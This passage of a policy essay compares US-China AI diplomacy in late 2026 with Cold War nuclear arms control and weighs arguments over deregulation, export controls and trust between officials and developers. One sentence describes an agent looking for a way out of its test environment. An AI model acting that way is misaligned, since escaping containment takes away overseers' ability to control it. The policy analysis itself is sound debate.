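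Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the military understanding would work or who would monitor it. The Chinese foreign ministry's account also described no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The leaders discussed AI in November, but the public learned little about whether the promised exchange had produced anything.

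Nye found different degrees of learning in five areas of the nuclear relationship. The talks on AI have reached some of the equivalent areas but not others:

| Area | The United States and the Soviet Union | The United States and China on AI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive power | Leaders came to see nuclear war as unwinnable | Both leaders acknowledge risks |
| Control problems | A hotline, and devices against unauthorised use | An incident channel, and humans in military decisions |
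| Proliferation | A treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons | No announced agreement |
| Stability of the arms race | Limits on missile defences and launchers | No limits, and tighter American chip controls |
| Structure of forces | Missiles that could survive a first strike | No clear equivalent |

The agreements so far deal with control problems, which both countries can work on without slowing AI development. After the Cold War hotline opened in 1963, the two superpowers added thousands of warheads. A channel for AI incidents could keep a runaway system from starting a war, as the hotline might have done after an accidental launch, but it would not stop either country from building the system.

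Small agreements might still lead to larger ones. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* quoted the consultant George Chen, who thought farm trade was an easier place to start than AI or chips and could help build trust. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in Miami in December.

China's official position is friendlier to international rules than America's. In July Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards at a conference in Shanghai. China gives up little by making these statements, and a country that is behind in chips has an interest in rules that slow the leader. China's ministries also opposed the new limits on its access to chips. None of this shows that Xi is insincere. Bessent claims that China won't pause, but the United States hasn't tested this. It could test both that claim and Xi's sincerity by proposing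 a specific limit that it could verify and that would require both countries to give something up, as Fermi and Rabi suggested for the hydrogen bomb in 1949.

### Whether a race requires weaker rules

Governments can try to win the AI race and still regulate AI companies. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a legal scholar at Peking University, argues that many have instead accepted the "Regulation Sacrifice", the idea that a country must give up safety rules to stay ahead. He gives the example of a ten-year ban on state AI laws that the US House of Representatives passed in May 2025. Supporters warned that without the ban, America would lose to China. It did not become law.

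Abiri does not dispute that countries are competing. He asks whether deregulation would make the winner more secure, and finds three assumptions behind the claim that it would. One is that moving faster produces a lasting lead. Abiri replies that AI capabilities spread too quickly for that, and cites a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese models from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months. He thinks it makes no sense to give up permanent protections for an advantage that lasts a few months.

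The figure is old by the standards of AI, and a benchmark percentage doesn't show how many months behind a country is. It also supports Bessent as much as Abiri, because if the gap is tiny, deregulation cannot create a secure lead, but even a short delay might let China pull ahead.

The next assumption is that regulation slows innovation substantially. Abiri argues that clear rules can speed it up by reducing uncertainty, citing research on environmental regulation, including a review that found generally small effects on competitiveness. But environmental rules mostly raise costs, whereas a compulsory pre-release test takes time. When companies are a few months apart, a 60-day test could use up much of a lead. If all of them had to take the same test, their order would change less, so delay is a stronger objection to national rules in an international race than to rules for a race within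 one country.

The last assumption is that a faster race makes a country safer on balance. Abiri considers three periods, taken from Amodei's 2023 testimony to Congress. In the near term, he expects weaker rules to leave countries more exposed to cyberattacks and disinformation. Later, AI models without safeguards could help small groups make biological weapons, and in the long term a race without rules would end with AGI that nobody can control. His point about weapons is the most persuasive, because an American model could help a terrorist whether or not America is ahead of China.

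Even so, the rapid spread of capabilities is a problem for Abiri too. If a dangerous ability reaches every country within months, one country's safeguards protect it only until a less careful country releases a similar model. That is a better argument for international rules than for national ones. His conclusion that the only way to win is not to play also goes beyond his evidence, which supports racing with rules at least as well as it supports not racing.

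### The case for keeping a lead

Amodei makes the strongest case for a lead, and he agrees with most of what Abiri says about rules. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared a war between a country with AI and one without it to marines fighting medieval swordsmen. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he wants democracies to share supply chains for AI, keep their adversaries out and tighten controls on chip exports. He was already asking for outside tests and government power to block models, and he proposed both again in November. Anthropic proposed that these rules apply only to developers that train models above a certain size and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

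This plan works because a country can widen its lead by slowing its rival as well as by speeding up. Suppose the United States is 12 months ahead and both countries advance at the same pace. If chip controls cut China's pace by a third, China makes 16 months' progress in the next two years, and the American lead grows to 20 months. The United States could then spend eight months on safety and still be a year ahead. The government can regulate AI and keep its lead if it spends the time that way, though Rendall and colleagues doubt that the current administration would.

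The plan also assumes that China does not respond. Its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures after the November chip rules, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, and Bessent linked China's low orders for American chips to its effort to make its own. In the long run, export controls could leave the United States with less influence over Chinese AI. They may also increase what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, which makes each side accept more risk to avoid losing. The missile treaty is some evidence for Amodei's side, since Soviet leaders became more willing to negotiate when they faced a strong American programme. But the United States was offering to limit the same technology on both sides, and it has not yet offered China a similar deal on AI.

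In a 2025 Gallup poll, about four in five American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and only about one in ten preferred speed. Most also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so many people evidently wanted both the rules and the lead. The support for rules is evidence against Abiri's view that restraint would be unpopular because the public is ready to see competition everywhere.

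People can easily support both AI rules and a national lead in AI when a pollster asks about them separately. To find out which they would give up, a researcher could randomly divide respondents into two groups, tell only one that China might continue developing AI, and ask both whether they support a slowdown. The difference between the groups would measure how much the argument about China changes support for a slowdown. It would not show how people would respond after months of hearing politicians repeat that argument, or after a serious accident.

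### Why officials and developers disagree

In September 2026 Bessent and Pachocki knew about the same attack on Hugging Face and the same rapid progress, but they drew opposite conclusions, partly because they answer for different failures. People will blame the American government if China overtakes the United States, and OpenAI if one of its models causes a disaster. Each man has most reason to dwell on the failure he would have to explain. This need not be cynical, since governments are supposed to worry about foreign rivals and engineers about their own machines.

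Officials and developers also see different evidence. Officials receive intelligence about Chinese cyberattacks and weapons, much of it secret. Developers work with unreleased models, read what their agents write and watch safeguards fail. Each group's best evidence supports its own fear, and often the group cannot show that evidence to the other. A researcher who has watched an agent look for a way out of its test environment may find the danger obvious, while a minister reads a summary of the same event alongside a summary of a Chinese attack.

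Officials also have to decide how far to trust the companies. Suppose an official puts the chance of a serious danger at 20 per cent, and thinks a company would warn of it 80 per cent of the time if it were real. If the official also thinks the company would give the same warning 60 per cent of the time when there was no danger, because it wants rules that keep out competitors, the warning raises the estimate only to 25 per cent. The same warning from an independent evaluator with a false alarm rate of only 10 per cent would raise it to about 67 per cent. Officials who suspect Amodei's motives can therefore give his warnings little weight without being careless about AI.

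Developers likewise have reason to discount what officials say about China, because a government that wants growth and military power benefits when a rival seems alarming. Evaluators embedded in AI companies and reporting to the government could reduce officials' distrust, since officials would no longer have to take a company's word about its models. But developers would still have to trust what the government says about the race, because no American evaluator works inside a Chinese laboratory.
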